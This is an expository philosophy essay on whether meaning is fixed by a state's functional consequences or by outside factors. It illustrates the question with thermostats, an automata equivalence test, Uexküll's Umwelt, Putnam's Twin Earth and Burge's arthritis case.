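# Meaning as functional consequence in animals and machines

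## Distinctions, states and content

Biologists, engineers and philosophers all describe parts of animals and machines as carrying meaning. When a cell in a frog's brain responds to small moving specks, people say that it signals a fly. When a vending machine accepts some discs and rejects others, people say that it recognises a coin. In both cases something outside the system makes a difference inside it, and theories of content are meant to explain why that inner difference means one thing rather than another, if it means anything. One family of theories explains its meaning by the later states and behaviour it causes in the system. Critics think these effects aren't enough to determine meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* recounts, Hilary Putnam used a story about a planet whose "water" is a different chemical to argue in 1975 that what a word refers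 to depends on the speaker's surroundings. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that a person's thoughts depend partly on how the people around them use their words. Other philosophers think that content also depends on the past, especially evolutionary history.

It is hard to state this disagreement precisely without a few technical words. A thermostat is enough to introduce nearly all of them.

### States and distinctions

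A state, in the loosest sense, is the condition a system is in at some moment. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whose definitions appear in Principia Cybernetica Web's *State*, required little more than that an observer could recognise the condition if it recurred. Engineers usually use a stricter definition. *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, Lee and Seshia's textbook on computers that control physical equipment, defines a system's state as whatever about its past still affects how it reacts to present or future inputs. The counter at a car park entrance has a state in this sense. If it shows 5, the next arrival raises it to 6, regardless of the order in which earlier cars came and went.

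Their thermostat has two states, heating and cooling, where "cooling" means only that the heater is off. With the target at 20 °C, it works like this:

| Current state | Reading | Next state | Command to the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| heating | below 22 °C | heating | none |
| heating | 22 °C or above | cooling | turn off |
| cooling | above 18 °C | cooling | none |
| cooling | 18 °C or below | heating | turn on |

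Suppose the thermostat starts in the heating state and receives readings of 17, 20, 23 and 20 degrees. It stays in the heating state for the first two readings, switches to cooling at 23, and remains in the cooling state when the temperature falls back to 20. So the thermostat is heating at the first reading of 20 and cooling at the second. Engineers build in the gap between the two thresholds because, with a single threshold, the heater would switch on and off whenever the temperature hovered near the target.

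A *distinction* is a difference in a system's internal state that separates some of its possible inputs from others. While it is heating, this thermostat separates readings of 22 or more from all lower readings, so it treats 5 degrees the same as 21. Its two states also separate histories of readings by whether the latest extreme was 18 or below, or 22 or above. Many differences in the world do not affect its state. For example, a cold room and a cold draught on the thermostat's casing give the same readings, so its state does not distinguish them.

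Even very simple things make distinctions, though. A puddle that freezes on colder nights and stays liquid on warmer ones also has two states that distinguish those nights, but few people would say that the ice means anything.

### Vehicle, content and reference

The *content* of a state is what it represents, or how it represents the world as being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the belief that water is a liquid at room temperature. The belief's content is that a certain substance has a certain property under certain conditions, and the belief is true if the world is that way.

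The *vehicle* is the physical or computational item that carries the content. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe a shopper who can either write a list on paper or memorize it. Ink and brain tissue are different vehicles, but here they carry the same content. Content and vehicle can also be separated in thermostats. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, ascribes three beliefs to a simple thermostat (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room be OK. He observes that these ascribed beliefs vary less across possible thermostats than the mechanisms that measure and represent the temperature.

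Properties of the content are easily mistaken for properties of the vehicle. McCarthy points out that when we describe a thermostat with the sentence "The room is too cold", the sentence's internal structure belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's. The sentence has a subject and a predicate, but that is no reason to expect two matching parts inside the thermostat.

*Reference* is narrower than content. The reference of a word or state is the thing, kind or property in the world that it is about, and two states can share a reference but differ in content. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman, yet, as Dennett and Haugeland point out, someone may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did. A state can also have content without having a reference. Believing in Poseidon is different from believing in Santa Claus, although neither exists. Suppose two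 thermostats are in the same room at 20 degrees, one set to 16 and the other to 24. On McCarthy's way of talking, the first believes that the room is too hot and the second believes that it is too cold. Both beliefs are about the temperature of the same room.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* defines a representation, in the broad sense, as an object with properties such as content, reference, truth conditions and a truth value.

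### Being wrong

If a state represents the world as being some way, the world may fail to be that way. Most theorists treat the possibility of such *misrepresentation* as a test of whether there is any content to talk about. The puddle never freezes by mistake, because there is nothing that its freezing is supposed to match. (Some single beliefs cannot be false, such as the belief that 7 is odd, but anyone who can hold that belief can be wrong about plenty of other things.)

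McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, describes the instructions for an electric blanket. They warn the owner not to put the control on a radiator, where it will "think" that the entire room is hot and leave the bed too cold, or on a draughty window sill, where the opposite happens. In both places the control works normally and enters the state it always enters at that temperature, but if that state is about the room, it is wrong.

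A system can also malfunction without misrepresenting anything. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house once grew too hot, he wondered which of his thermostats had the mistaken belief. By his account, none did. A valve had stuck, so the system could not shut off the hot water. Misrepresentation is therefore more specific than malfunction, since it is a mismatch between the content of a state and the way things are.

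Correlation alone does not explain how a state can be wrong. The blanket control's cold state goes with cold rooms, but a cold sill can also cause it. If a state represents whatever conditions cause it, the cold state represents "cold room or cold sill" rather than just "cold room", and the control on the sill made no error. Every apparent error then becomes another condition that the state correctly represents. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

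The objection works against that strict rule, but people sometimes state it as if it worked against any use of correlation. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, consider a looser rule, on which a belief has a condition as its content exactly when the two are positively correlated. Positive correlation means only that the condition is more probable when the belief occurs than in general. The belief can therefore occur without the condition, so error is possible.

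Suppose someone sleeps under the blanket for 100 nights, and the room is cold on 30 of them. The control goes into its cold state on 28 of the cold nights, and also on 7 of the 70 mild nights, because somebody left it on the sill. The room is therefore cold on 28 of the 35 nights when the state occurs, or 80 per cent, against 30 per cent overall. This is a positive correlation with 7 false alarms, as Sober and his co-authors would expect. But the control's casing was cold on exactly those 35 nights. If the state is about the casing, there were no false alarms, and the state correlates better with the casing than with the room. Correlation allows a state to be wrong about a condition that somebody has already picked out, but it does not determine which condition the state is about. A rule that favoured the best correlate would favour a content on which the control is never wrong. Sober and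 colleagues go on to identify circumstances in which natural selection would lead organisms to a belief that X rather than a belief that X or Y, but that argument relies on more than correlation.

### Internal duplicates

Two systems are *internal duplicates* when they are exactly alike inside, whatever their surroundings and history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a penny, whose exact duplicate must have the same shape but need not be in the same pocket. If minds have non-physical properties, as dualists believe, duplicates must match in those too. Two thermostats from the same production line, both in the heating state, can be internal duplicates even if one hangs in a bedroom and the other in a greenhouse. If they receive the same readings from now on, they will go through the same states.

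The two main positions on content are claims about such pairs:

- *Internalism*: for any two possible systems, if they are internal duplicates, then each state of one has the same content as the corresponding state of the other.
- *Externalism*: there could be internal duplicates whose corresponding states differ in content, because their surroundings, community or history differ.

One possible pair of twins whose contents differ is enough to establish externalism, which is why its defenders put so much effort into inventing such cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* makes the same distinction in terms of dependence. Internalists hold that contents depend only on properties of the body, such as those of the brain. Externalists hold that contents depend on outside things "in a constitutive manner", meaning that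 those things help make a content what it is.

Internalists and externalists disagree about constitutive dependence, that is, whether a difference outside the system could change the content even if everything inside stayed the same. Nobody disputes the causal dependence. An internalist can accept that cold air causes the thermostat to change state, and that the state is about the air. Content that internal duplicates must share is *narrow*, and content that depends partly on things outside the system is *wide* (some authors write "broad"). Many philosophers accept both kinds of content and think a single belief can have both, so they are internalists about one and externalists about the other.

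One of the two thermostats responds to the air in a bedroom and the other to the air in a greenhouse, so there is a good case that their states differ in reference. Whether the states also differ in content depends on how closely content is tied to reference. Much of the argument is about that relation, so the example can't settle the question by itself.

As engineers define it, a system's state includes everything about its past that still affects how it reacts. Two car-park counters can both stand at 5 after very different days of traffic, and nothing either counter does later will reveal how it reached 5. An externalist who appeals to history thinks that a past difference can affect content even if it has left no trace inside the system.

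The definitions also assume an agreed boundary between inside and outside. The furnace, for example, is outside the thermostat but inside the heating system.

### Derived and original intentionality

Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean aboutness, which has no special connection to intending to act. A belief can be about icebergs, while an iceberg is not about anything. Some things seem to be about others only because people use them that way. A map shows where the river is because mapmakers and walkers treat the blue line as a river. Dennett and Haugeland make the same point about an encyclopedia, and then imagine someone loading all its articles into a computer that answers typed questions. On the usual view the computer is still a tool, even if naive users might feel that they were talking to somebody, and its answers get their meaning from the people who built and consult it. Aboutness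 that depends on the aboutness of something else is *derived intentionality*. *Original intentionality* is aboutness without that dependence, and people's thoughts are the standard candidate.

The conference paper *Why I’m Not a Content Pragmatist* sets out two possibilities for original intentionality. Either it is a fundamental feature of the universe, or it comes from natural facts that do not themselves involve aboutness. In the second case, those facts might lie in the organism's surroundings or ancestry, so a meaning can be original without being internal.

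Derived intentionality, on the other hand, can change while the inside of the device stays the same. Dennett and Haugeland describe a vending machine built to accept US quarters and later moved to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as US quarters, so the machine goes into the same accepting state for either coin. Accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake in the United States, but in Panama the mistake is accepting a US quarter. The machine works as before, and only what its users want from it has changed.

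Few people object to this result for a vending machine, but philosophers disagree when Dennett applies the same treatment to people. He rejects original intentionality and holds that whatever stores the shopper's list in the brain has the same status as the ink on the paper. The essay lists Jerry Fodor, John Searle, Fred Dretske, Burge and Saul Kripke on the other side. They would all say there is a fact about what a person's thought means, whether or not any interpreter could find it out.

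### Three questions

Discussions of simple devices often fail to distinguish three questions. What gives a state any content? What gives it this content rather than another? Does the content matter to the system itself, as opposed to the people who built or use it?

Tonneau, reviewing William Ramsey's book *Representation Reconsidered*, notes that most philosophical work has tried to explain how representations get their content, for instance what makes a picture a picture of a rabbit. Ramsey was asking what properties a thing needs to be a representation in the first place. In *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, Ramsey (2016) treats functional role and content as separate things to explain, and suggests that some theories considered rivals are complementary because they explain different things. McCarthy requires very little for something to have content. He considers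 it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. His limiting case is the thermostat, which he compares to the number one, with a stone as zero.

Anyone who accepts that the thermostat's state has content must still say what that content is. McCarthy attributes beliefs about the temperature to his thermostat, but says that it has no opinion about whether the heat is on. Yet the two states of Lee and Seshia's thermostat correspond exactly to whether the heat is on, and only loosely to the temperature, since either state can occur at any reading between 18 and 22 degrees. The heating state might mean that the room is too cold, that the heater is on, or that the air has not reached 22 degrees since it last fell to 18. It is also unclear whether the content concerns the air in the room or the sensor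 itself. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, a post on the Brains blog, raises the same problem for the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex, by asking why we should suppose that it represents events in the world rather than events in the retina. Philosophers use the term *indeterminacy* for cases where all the facts that are supposed to fix a content are compatible with several candidates.

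Whether the content matters to the system is a separate question. If the room stays cold, the people in it shiver, but it is not obvious that anything has gone badly for the thermostat. McCarthy ascribes a goal to it. Dennett and Haugeland set out the common reply, which they give for the automated encyclopedia, that a tool has no goals of its own, only artificial ones derived from ours. McCarthy also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. Its state still changes as the room cools, and McCarthy would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so may help whoever comes to fix it. Even if we grant him that, and grant that the state has a definite content, we can still ask what the content does for the thermostat.

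## Meaning defined by functional consequence

McCarthy wants to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone cuts its wires to the furnace. This is hard to accept on a theory that explains meaning by consequences, because the thermostat's state no longer affects the heating. If the state's effects gave it its meaning, cutting the wires should have changed or removed that meaning. Whether cutting them does so depends on what counts as a consequence. Automata theory, the mathematical study of idealised machines that step from state to state, offers an exact answer.

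### The equivalence test

Take a device that receives inputs one at a time and responds to each, even if the response is to do nothing. Two of its internal states are *equivalent* if, whatever finite sequence of inputs came next, the device would respond in the same way from either state. Write R(p, w) for the responses that the device gives when it starts in state p and receives the sequence w. Then:

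p ≡ q if and only if R(p, w) = R(q, w) for every finite sequence w.

Two internal states of a system are equivalent when every further sequence of inputs would produce the same behavior from either state. A single sequence that brings out different responses is therefore enough to show that two states are not equivalent. The proposal is that two states mean the same to the system exactly when they are equivalent. The mathematics defines only the equivalence relation, and the dispute is over the philosophical claim that this relation deserves to be called sameness of meaning.

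John Myhill and Anil Nerode used the same idea in a theorem they proved at the University of Chicago in 1957. The theorem concerns machines that read a string of symbols and then accept or reject it. Two strings are equivalent if, whatever symbols are then added to both, the machine should accept both or reject both. A machine with finitely many states can do the sorting if and only if the strings fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such machine has one state for each class. That machine is unique, apart from the names of its states. Its states distinguish between past strings only when the difference could still affect whether the machine should accept, which is close to how Lee and Seshia define a state.

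Their thermostat is heating after readings of 17 and 20 degrees, and cooling after readings of 17, 20, 23 and 20. If the next reading is 21, it sends no command in either case. But if the next reading is 22, it sends "turn off" in the first case and nothing in the second, so the two histories are not equivalent.

### A device with three levels

A hypothetical wheeled device has a light sensor and a bumper. The sensor sends a reading once a minute, and the device stores it as dark, dim or bright until the next one arrives. It moves while the stored level is dark and rests otherwise. Someone who watches it for a week on an empty floor, where nothing touches the bumper, will see only two kinds of behaviour and may well conclude that dim and bright mean the same to it. A touch on the bumper could show otherwise, if the device responds differently when the stored level is dim than when it is bright.

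| Stored level | Left alone | Touched |
|---|---|---|
| dark | moves | goes on moving |
| dim | rests | retreats |
| bright | rests | stays where it is |

A single touch shows whether the stored light level is dim or bright, but only if it comes before the next light reading. That reading overwrites the stored level, and no later sequence of inputs can reveal the difference.

The definition refers to every possible sequence, but an engineer with the wiring diagram can check it in finite time. She first groups the states that give the same response to each individual input. If some input sends members of a group to states in different groups, she splits that group, and she repeats this until no group splits. In a machine with n states, any two states that are not equivalent will respond differently to some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs. For the wheeled device, the first step puts each state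 in a group of its own.

Now suppose that nobody ever touches the device. Dim and bright then never lead to different behaviour, but they still differ in meaning on this definition because a touch would have produced different responses. Suppose a second device is identical except that its bumper wire was never connected. If nobody touches either device, both behave the same way, but dim and bright differ in meaning only in the first. Counting possible consequences seems the right choice for a defender of the definition, because otherwise a state's meaning would depend on whether anybody happened to touch the device.

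A defender of this definition has to say beforehand which inputs count as possible. For this device, they are three light readings and a touch. A technician could rewire the device so that a bell rang whenever the memory held the voltage for dim. If rewiring counted as an input, almost any physical difference inside a machine could have some consequence, and hardly any two states would be equivalent.

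Cutting the bumper wire shows how far this view is from correlational accounts of content. The light sensor still works, and the memory still holds different voltages for dim and bright light, as reliably as before. But no input on the list any longer has a different effect depending on which voltage the memory holds, so on this view the two states now mean the same thing, even though the only change was downstream of them.

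The puddle from the earlier example also passes the test. A pebble splashes into the puddle when it is liquid and skids across when it is frozen, so the two states are not equivalent. We therefore can't use equivalence to determine which things have meaning. It is better suited to determining when two states mean the same thing to a system whose states already mean something to it.

### Uexküll, MacKay and Bateson

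The early twentieth-century biologist Jakob von Uexküll came to a related view by asking what an animal's surroundings are like for the animal. Ay and Löhr (2018), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, quote his account of the *function-circle*, or functional cycle. An animal responds to only some of the stimuli that act on it. Its responses change the outer world, and the changed world alters the next stimuli, so the cycle runs through the surroundings as well as the animal. Uexküll's best-known example is the tick. The smell of butyric acid from a mammal's skin makes it let go of its twig, landing on hair makes it crawl about, and warm bare skin makes it bore in. Each response helps expose the tick to the next stimulus. What an animal can perceive and what it can affect make up its *Umwelt*, the world as it exists for that animal.

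Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, explicitly included possible consequences in his account of meaning. His papers from the 1950s and 1960s appear in *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (1969). Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, quotes his definition, which identifies a message's meaning with its "selective function": the message selects one state of conditional readiness for goal-directed activity from the recipient's possible states. A conditional readiness is a disposition to do something if something else happens. Suppose a friend tells you the pharmacy shuts at six. You may go on reading with no outward change, but you are now ready to get up at half past five if your headache is worse. On MacKay's definition, the message meant that change in readiness. It could mean something else to a person with no headache, since he held that meaning is a relationship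 between a message and its recipient. His definition also gives a reason to exclude the puddle, because it requires the recipient to have goals.

Adams complains that he cannot find a good account in MacKay's work of what makes a state *about* one thing rather than another. He also thinks that MacKay's "meaning" is not the sort of content that could be false. The complaint seems fair, because a change of readiness can be useful or harmful, but MacKay's definition does not say what would make one false. Dennett had a similar view to MacKay's in 1969. In a passage that Adams quotes, Dennett called it a conceptual mistake to suppose that a stimulus means something to an animal before the animal determines what to do about it.

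The best-known slogan in this tradition is the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's definition of the elementary unit of information as "a difference which makes a difference". *Form, Substance, and Difference* (Bateson, 1970) argues that a piece of chalk contains infinitely many differences, such as those between where each molecule is and where it might have been, but that only a few of them become information. A difference can have effects because the nerve pathways it travels along have their own supply of energy and are ready to be triggered. A hammer blow supplies the force that drives a nail, whereas a stimulus to a nerve fibre only sets off a process that the cell itself powers. Even an absence can have effects in this way. A tax form that you never send contains no energy, but it can still prompt the tax office to act.

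Bateson's slogan leaves open what kind of difference has to result. He was willing to describe a heat engine as a sense organ triggered by a temperature difference, so his account covers many things that nobody would call a mind. He also held that the mental world "is not limited by the skin", so he was not an internalist. People who explain meaning by what a signal does still disagree about where the relevant effects are. In *Scale-Free Communication?*, Rorot (2025) extends the idea of "meaning as control" from ecological psychology to connect signals between cells with signals between whole organisms.

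### The Umwelt in mathematical form

Ay and Löhr model Uexküll's cycle with four parts (the world, the sensors, the agent's internal state and the actuators) and a rule for how each one changes. The rules can involve chance. For instance, the sensor rule gives the probability of each reading for each state of the world. The world's next state depends on its current state and on what the actuators do.

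In their usage, a set of world states is a distinction if knowing the agent's internal state is enough to decide whether the world is in that set. The word refers to the set of world states, not to the internal difference that separates it from others. Suppose the wheeled device's stored level sorts world states into dark, dim and bright. Then "dim" is a distinction, and so is "dark or bright". "Dim because of cloud" is not, because the stored level doesn't determine whether cloud is the cause. Three classes yield eight distinctions, if we count the empty set and the set of all world states. The collection of an agent's distinctions always contains the complement of each member and the union of any finite or countably infinite list of members. Mathematicians call such a collection a *σ-algebra* and use it to represent what an observer can tell.

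An agent can learn more by acting than from its present sensor reading alone. Two dim places may give the same reading now, but if the device rolls forward a metre, the reading turns bright in one case and stays dim in the other. Ay and Löhr therefore treat two states of the world as equivalent for an agent if, for every sequence of actions, they would give the same probabilities for the sensor readings that follow. This reverses the automata test, which compares two inner states by varying the inputs and looking at the behaviour. Ay and Löhr call the collection of distinctions available to the agent in this way W_int.

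An outside observer who knows how the world works can attribute further distinctions to the agent. She starts with the distinctions that the sensors make immediately. She then adds any difference between world states that, under some action, changes the probability of ending up on a given side of a distinction already in the collection, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The resulting collection, W_ext, always contains W_int. Ay and Löhr show that it can be larger, using a five-state world in which the agent only watches and its sensor reads either 0 or 1.

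| World state | Reading | Next world state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, with equal chances | 2 or 3, with equal chances |
| 2 | always 0 | 4 |
| 3 | always 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, with equal chances | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, with equal chances | 5 |

The readings are like a series of fair coin tosses whether the world starts in state 1, 4 or 5. From state 1, the first reading is random, the second depends on whether the world happened to go to 2 or 3, and all the later ones come from state 4. The agent cannot tell 1, 4 and 5 apart however long it watches, so it has three classes and eight distinctions. The observer, who knows the table, can separate 1 from 4 and 5 because 1 leads to states that the sensor does distinguish from 4, so the observer has four classes and sixteen distinctions.

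Ay and Löhr take the smaller collection to be the Umwelt. They prove that, under some technical conditions, one can always replace the world's mechanism with another that involves only the distinctions in W_int and gives the agent the same readings. In the five-state world, state 1 could lead straight to state 4 without changing the agent's readings.

This definition works better for what an agent could find out than for what matters to it. Ay and Löhr work out which states of the world are equivalent by considering every possible sequence of actions, setting aside the agent's memory and its own way of choosing actions. Rewiring the wheeled device to ignore the difference between dim and bright would leave W_int unchanged, because the sensor and the world would be the same. They also point out that an agent with one sensor for each of two conditions need not have any part that registers the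 two together, even though the combination follows logically. W_int sets an upper limit on the distinctions that could have consequences for an agent with a given body, and the agent's wiring determines which of them do.

The two tests also give different results in the opposite case, an agent that acts without sensing anything. Such an agent has no Umwelt on their definition, however much it changes the world. A clockwork toy that rolls left and then right has inequivalent inner states, because they lead to different movements. But those states don't distinguish anything in the toy's surroundings, and it would be odd to say that they mean something to it.

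### What a defender has to choose

The equivalence test described so far depends only on outward behaviour. Suppose the wheeled device can store "bright" in either of two memory cells, depending on whether the previous reading was dark or dim, and that the choice of cell can never affect what the device does. By the test, the two memory states mean the same, much as a shopping list means the same in ink or in pencil. That result is welcome, but the test also treats as equivalent some cases that many people would want to distinguish. For example, two pupils might give the same response to every question about multiplication, one by calculating and the other by recalling an enormous table.

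A defender of this view who thinks it matters how a state produces behaviour must also count the state's effects on other inner states. Philosophers call the part a state plays in inference, decision and the control of behaviour its conceptual role. Including these inner effects makes meaning less definite. The smallest machine with a given pattern of behaviour is unique, but countless larger machines behave in the same way, and we can't say what inner role a state has until we have divided the system into parts.

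A state's meaning also depends on how far downstream we look for its consequences. If the thermostat's outputs are the commands at its terminals, cutting the wires to the furnace doesn't change the states' consequences, and McCarthy's verdict can stand. If the output is the heat in the room, the two states have the same consequences once the wires are cut, so they no longer differ in meaning. Bateson describes each step along a pathway as a map of the step before, which leaves no obvious place to stop. Some theorists look to the mechanism that uses the state, which they call its *consumer*.

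A test can also be too short to reveal a difference. If the wheeled device reacted to its stored level only at the third touch, anyone who tested it with two touches would conclude that dim and bright were equivalent. The limit of n − 1 inputs solves this problem for a machine whose states we can count, but we can't apply it to a hare because we can't count a hare's states.

It is hard to choose the right grain for describing behaviour. If retreating at 10 centimetres a second and at 10.1 count as different behaviour, hardly any two states of a real animal will be equivalent. If the only options are approaching, avoiding and staying put, many states that seem to differ in meaning will count as equivalent. The problem is worse when behaviour is partly random. Suppose that a touch makes an animal retreat 50 per cent of the time in one state, 54 per cent in a second and 58 per cent in a third,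 and that we ignore differences of less than five points. The first state then means the same as the second, and the second the same as the third, so the first and third should also mean the same, but they differ by eight points. Requiring exactly equal probabilities would avoid this inconsistency, but no experiment could confirm that they were equal.

It is safer to claim only that consequences determine which states differ in meaning, not what each state means. A stronger theory could define a state's meaning as everything the system would do from that state, for every sequence of inputs. Under that definition, adding a horn that sounds at every touch would change the meaning of all three of the device's stored levels, even though the device would still sort light exactly as it did before.

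### The same device with a different sensor

The safer claim faces a problem when we compare devices. If we replace the light sensor, which sends 0, 1 or 2 volts for dark, dim or bright, with a temperature sensor that sends the same voltages for cold, mild or hot, the rest of the device is unchanged. The device now moves when it is cold and rests when it is mild or hot, and a touch makes it retreat if it is mild and stay if it is hot. It still responds to every series of voltages and touches exactly as it did before. But the middle state, which used to correspond to dim light, now corresponds to mild air. So if that state was ever about light, its consequences can't have made it so.

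The consequences differ only if we describe them partly in terms of what is outside the device, by saying that it used to back away in dim places and now backs away in mild ones. From the socket inwards, the device is the same before and after the swap, so an internalist has to find any difference in content there or accept that there isn't one.

The mathematician Max Newman made a more general point of this kind in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that perception gives us knowledge of little more than the structure of the physical world. We can know that the relations among physical things match the relations among our perceptions, without knowing what the things or their relations are. Newman objected that this is hardly any knowledge at all. Logicians treat a relation as a collection of pairs, so we can give any set with enough members whatever structure we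 like by choosing the right pairs. For example, a spoon, a stamp and a bus have the same order structure as dark, dim and bright if we list the pairs "spoon before stamp, stamp before bus, spoon before bus". So if we say only that the device's states match the structure of *something*, we say little more than that there are at least three things. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

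The usual reply to Newman's argument is to require real relations, such as causal ones, instead of arbitrary lists. This rules out the spoon, which has never caused a voltage in the device, but it doesn't rule out temperature. Cold, mild and hot stand in a real physical order, and with the new sensor they cause the three states. The internalist also can't use the causal link to light to show that the states are about light, because that link lies partly outside the device. The sensor swap is therefore harder to answer than Newman's argument, although his applies more widely.

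An internalist might redraw the boundary to include the sensor. The two devices are then no longer duplicates, and their inputs are light and heat instead of voltages. This deals with the swap, but it fixes content only as far as the sensor's surface. If one complete light-sensing device is in a field and another is in a cellar lit only by a fire, the first device's states could be about daylight and the second's about the fire, but the redrawn boundary does not settle whether they are. It secures only something like "dim light on the photocell", just as the electric blanket's control was never wrong about its own casing.

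People who work with animals may be most drawn to the reply that three levels are far too few. An animal can darken its view without cooling the air by closing its eyes, whereas walking into the shade usually changes both light and temperature. With enough actions and senses, a state that tracks light will play a different role in the animal's life from one that tracks temperature. This reply has some merit, since by Ay and Löhr's test, closing an eyelid would produce different readings in the light world and the heat world. But the difference is in how the world responds, and an internalist can use it only once it has left a trace inside the animal, for example because the animal has learned what closing its eyes does. Even then, the trace narrows the candidates without reducing them to one. As Ay and Löhr remark, an agent's model of the world can be perfect for everything the agent could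 observe and still be wrong about aspects it has no way to infer.

An internalist can also accept the result. On this view, the middle state means the same in both devices and differs only in whether it refers to light or temperature. The shared meaning would then be narrow content, most easily stated as the instruction "rest, but retreat if something touches you." Consequences seem well suited to fixing instructions, and this one is the same whichever sensor is in the socket. But an instruction is not true or false. If the light sensor sticks at 1 volt in a bright room, the device will retreat when touched, and we would like to say that it has mistaken a bright room for a dim one. The instruction is not about rooms or light, so an internalist who wants to call this a mistake needs a content that the consequences have not fixed.

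## Putnam's and Burge's case for outside factors

Replacing the wheeled device's light sensor with a temperature sensor didn't change its inner workings, but its states then responded to temperature instead of light. Hilary Putnam tried to show that something similar is possible for people, by describing two people who match in every inner respect but talk about different things. His example is a reply to internalists who might hope that, because people are far more complicated than the device, a person's memories, beliefs and senses together leave only one thing that a given thought could be about.

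### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, attacked two assumptions that he thought earlier philosophers had never questioned. The first was that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state, one that doesn't require anything outside the speaker to exist. The second was that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it is true of, so words with the same meaning must have the same extension, although philosophers accepted that words with the same extension can differ in meaning. If both assumptions are right, two people in the same psychological state must use a word for the same things.

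Putnam's counterexample is a planet called Twin Earth, which is like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rain has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and at normal temperatures nobody could tell them apart without chemistry. The people there also call their liquid "water". In 1750, when nobody on either planet knows the relevant chemistry, Oscar lives on Earth and his exact double lives on Twin Earth. The argument then goes:

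1. Oscar and his twin are internal duplicates.
2. Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O, and his twin's refers to XYZ.
3. Words that differ in reference differ in meaning.
4. So Oscar and his twin mean different things by "water".
5. So what is inside a speaker does not settle what the speaker's words mean.

The argument is valid, so an internalist has to reject a premise. It also applies to thoughts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* explains. When Oscar says that water quenches thirst, he expresses a belief that is true if and only if H₂O quenches thirst. His twin's belief is true if and only if XYZ quenches thirst, so the two beliefs have different truth conditions.

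To explain how Oscar's word could exclude XYZ before anyone could detect the difference, Putnam imagines someone teaching the word by pointing at a glass and saying "this is water". The teacher means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that people nearby call water, and finding out which samples are the same liquid may take a lot of science. An English traveller who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would therefore have made a mistake that later chemists could correct. Putnam makes a similar claim about Archimedes and a piece of metal that passed every ancient test for gold. If we had shown Archimedes that it melted or conducted differently from his other samples, he would have suspected that it wasn't gold. His suspicion would make sense only if he had been using his word for a kind of metal, not just for anything that passed his tests.

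### Elms, beeches and experts

Strictly speaking, the first premise, that Oscar and his twin are exact duplicates, is false. About 60 per cent of the human body is water, so Oscar has H₂O in his cells and his twin has XYZ. This difference probably has nothing to do with what their words mean.

Putnam's example of elms and beeches avoids the problem. He admitted that he couldn't tell the two trees apart and had the same concept of both, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms. On a Twin Earth with the same trees but the two names switched, Putnam's twin has the same vague idea of a deciduous tree and says "elm" on the same occasions, but refers to beeches. Neither man has any elm or beech in his body, so they can match molecule for molecule.

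Putnam and his twin each know that the experts around them call certain trees "elms". An internalist might reply that this knowledge distinguishes elms for Putnam, but the same description is in both men's heads and picks out different trees because they live among different experts.

Putnam calls this reliance on experts the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. Everyone in the first two groups can use the word "gold" without knowing the test, because the community as a whole has it. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to run, rather than to a hammer. He conjectures that every language community has some words of this kind, though he thinks "chair" is not one of them.

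The example of water in 1750 involves a different outside factor. No expert on either planet could have told H₂O from XYZ then, so the difference in what "water" refers to has to come from the liquid itself.

### Burge's patient

Tyler Burge extended the argument to words that don't name natural substances or species, and he applied it directly to beliefs. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a patient who has many true beliefs about arthritis. He knows that he has had it for years, that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

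Burge then imagines the same man with the same diseases and pains, hearing and saying the same things, up to the moment when he tells the doctor his fear. But doctors and dictionaries in this community use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. According to Burge, the man now has no beliefs about arthritis, since neither he nor anyone around him uses the word with our meaning. His belief about his thigh differs from the one he has in the first situation, and it may be true.

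Putnam said that meanings "just ain't in the head". Burge thinks this gives the wrong impression, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Foundations of Mind*. In his view, the twins' thoughts are in their heads, but which thoughts they are depends partly on things outside.

Tim Crane rejects Burge's description of the first situation. The patient is disposed to say and do the same things in both communities, so Crane gives him the same concept in both, "tharthritis", which covers thighs as well as joints. On this view, the patient in our community has a true belief about tharthritis but chooses the wrong word for it. Gabriel Segal also denies that the patient shares the doctor's concept. The patient presumably understands the phrase "inflammation of the joints", and would never say that he had that in his thigh, which supports their case. If "arthritis" meant the same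 to him as to the doctor, it is hard to see how he could have made the mistake.

Burge can point out that the patient reacts by giving up his belief. If the patient had his own concept and had merely used the wrong word, he could have said so and kept the belief. This suggests that he intended to use the word as other people do, although someone who has just learned that he misused a word might drop the subject for the same reason.

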